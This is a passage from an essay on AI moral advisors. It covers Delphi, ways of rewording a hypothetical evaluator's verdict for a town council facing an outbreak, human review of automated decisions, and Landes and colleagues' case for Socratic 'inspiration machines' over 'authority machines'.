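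Warning people not to rely on a language model for moral advice is consistent with using one to guide an agent in a text adventure. An adult has moral judgment of her own and shouldn't hand it over to a language model, but the agent may have none, so a rough estimate of what people would condemn is better than nothing. This defence is weaker when the machine's actions affect people outside the game. Visitors to the Delphi demonstration saw a disclaimer and were free to ignore the answers. If a website automatically deleted posts that a Delphi-based detector classified as hateful, the people who wrote them would be subject to Delphi's judgment without having seen the disclaimer and with no way to ignore the classification.

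### Rewording the verdict

A maker who wants to leave the decision to the council could change the output in several ways.

| Design | What the council might read |
|---|---|
| Original verdict | "Moral: promotes survival" |
| Criterion stated in full | "Moral by this test: fewest deaths in the whole town this season (30 if sealed, 60 if not)" |
| Several criteria | "Survival: passes. Freedom of movement: fails. Maximin: fails" |
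| No moral word | "Promotes survival" |
| Questions | "Who would be at greater risk if you sealed the quarter, and what would you say to them?" |

Stating the criterion in full gives a resident something specific to dispute, such as the decision to count the whole town. The statement has to appear in every output, not just on a page of terms, because the maker can't predict where a verdict will end up. A disclosure law that applies regardless of how people use a score has the same advantage, since it doesn't depend on predicting that use.

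Giving verdicts under several criteria makes it obvious that a single "moral" verdict depends on which criterion is chosen. But a busy councillor may just count the results and conclude that the plan loses two to one. The software's maker could then change the outcome by adding a criterion the plan passes, such as the survival of people outside the quarter. The design is a better safeguard against automatic use, because software can't act on one pass and two fails until someone writes a rule for combining them, and that person can be asked to defend the rule.

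The maker could also drop the word "moral". This would remove the apparent endorsement, but readers may still conclude that they should seal the quarter. People in experiments drew similar conclusions from plain statements about good results. An automatic gate would work just as well with "promotes survival". SCHUFA's score, for example, was a percentage with no moral word in it, and the lender still refused the woman a loan.

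Changing the wording can't limit the force of a verdict that nobody reads. For many automated decisions, European law instead requires that the person affected at least be able to get a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. In the town, this would mean putting a reviewer between the evaluator and the police, with the power to refuse an order and enough time to think about it. The reviewer would also have to use that power sometimes, because if they approved every order within seconds, the process would still be automatic in practice.

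### Advisors that ask questions

The last design in the table comes from proposals for "Socratic" advisors, which question people instead of telling them what to do. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) defends a version developed by Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers. This advisor would supply relevant facts and point out vague concepts, biases and contradictions, without working from a fixed set of values. It would keep asking the user questions, such as why she thinks her reason is the best one and whether she has considered another.

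Landes and colleagues base their case on a distinction between two ways of learning from someone. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining and she believes him, she is deferring to him. If he points at the window and she looks, she finds out for herself. An "authority machine" gives users advice to accept at face value, while an "inspiration machine" gives them something to think through. Landes and colleagues count Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor, which starts from the user's own values, as an authority machine. People tend to think their own values are better than other people's, so users may feel that their moral work is done once they have entered their values. Giubilini also worked on a later proposal that is closer to the Socratic model. It is a language model trained on a person's past views and decisions, meant to prompt her to reflect on whether she lives by her values.

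Landes and colleagues raise several objections to moral deference. Someone who knows that an act is wrong but not why will struggle with the next case. She may also lose skills she doesn't practise, as people who habitually navigate by GPS become worse at finding their own way. Landes and colleagues also cite Iskra Fileva's argument that people owe it to their community to use their own moral judgment, because those who don't are free-riding on everyone else's. This last objection applies especially well to councillors, who owe a resident they sealed in a better explanation than that the evaluator called it moral.

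The other objections depend on what the advisor is for. Landes and colleagues want it to improve people morally, by which they mean improving their motives. By that standard, an advisor could fail even if everyone who followed it did the right thing. The people at risk in an outbreak would probably accept councillors whose motives hadn't improved, as long as they made the right decision. A long conversation about what "moral" means is also a poor use of time if the council has to decide by six o'clock.

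Landes and colleagues argue that no advisor's design is neutral, not even a Socratic one's, because it influences how users relate to the machine. This influence is separate from the builder's choice of criterion. Two advisors could use the same criterion and figures, yet one could encourage obedience and the other argument. Phrasing the output as a question doesn't guarantee that it will encourage argument. Most diners would hear "Are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" as a reproach. And a flat claim such as "eating steak is right because it will give you the most pleasure" can start someone thinking, if she takes it as something to accept or reject. The machine has to seem worth listening to without seeming to settle the question, which Landes and colleagues admit is difficult to design.

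The council doesn't have to treat the whole output the same way. Deference lets people learn things they could never check themselves, and few councillors can check an epidemic forecast. A machine advisor could reasonably give them a forecast of about 30 deaths if they seal the quarter and 60 if they don't, followed by the question of what they would say to the families inside. But the machine's maker would have chosen that question. If he had chosen to ask about the families of those who would die if the quarter stayed open, the vote might well go the other way.
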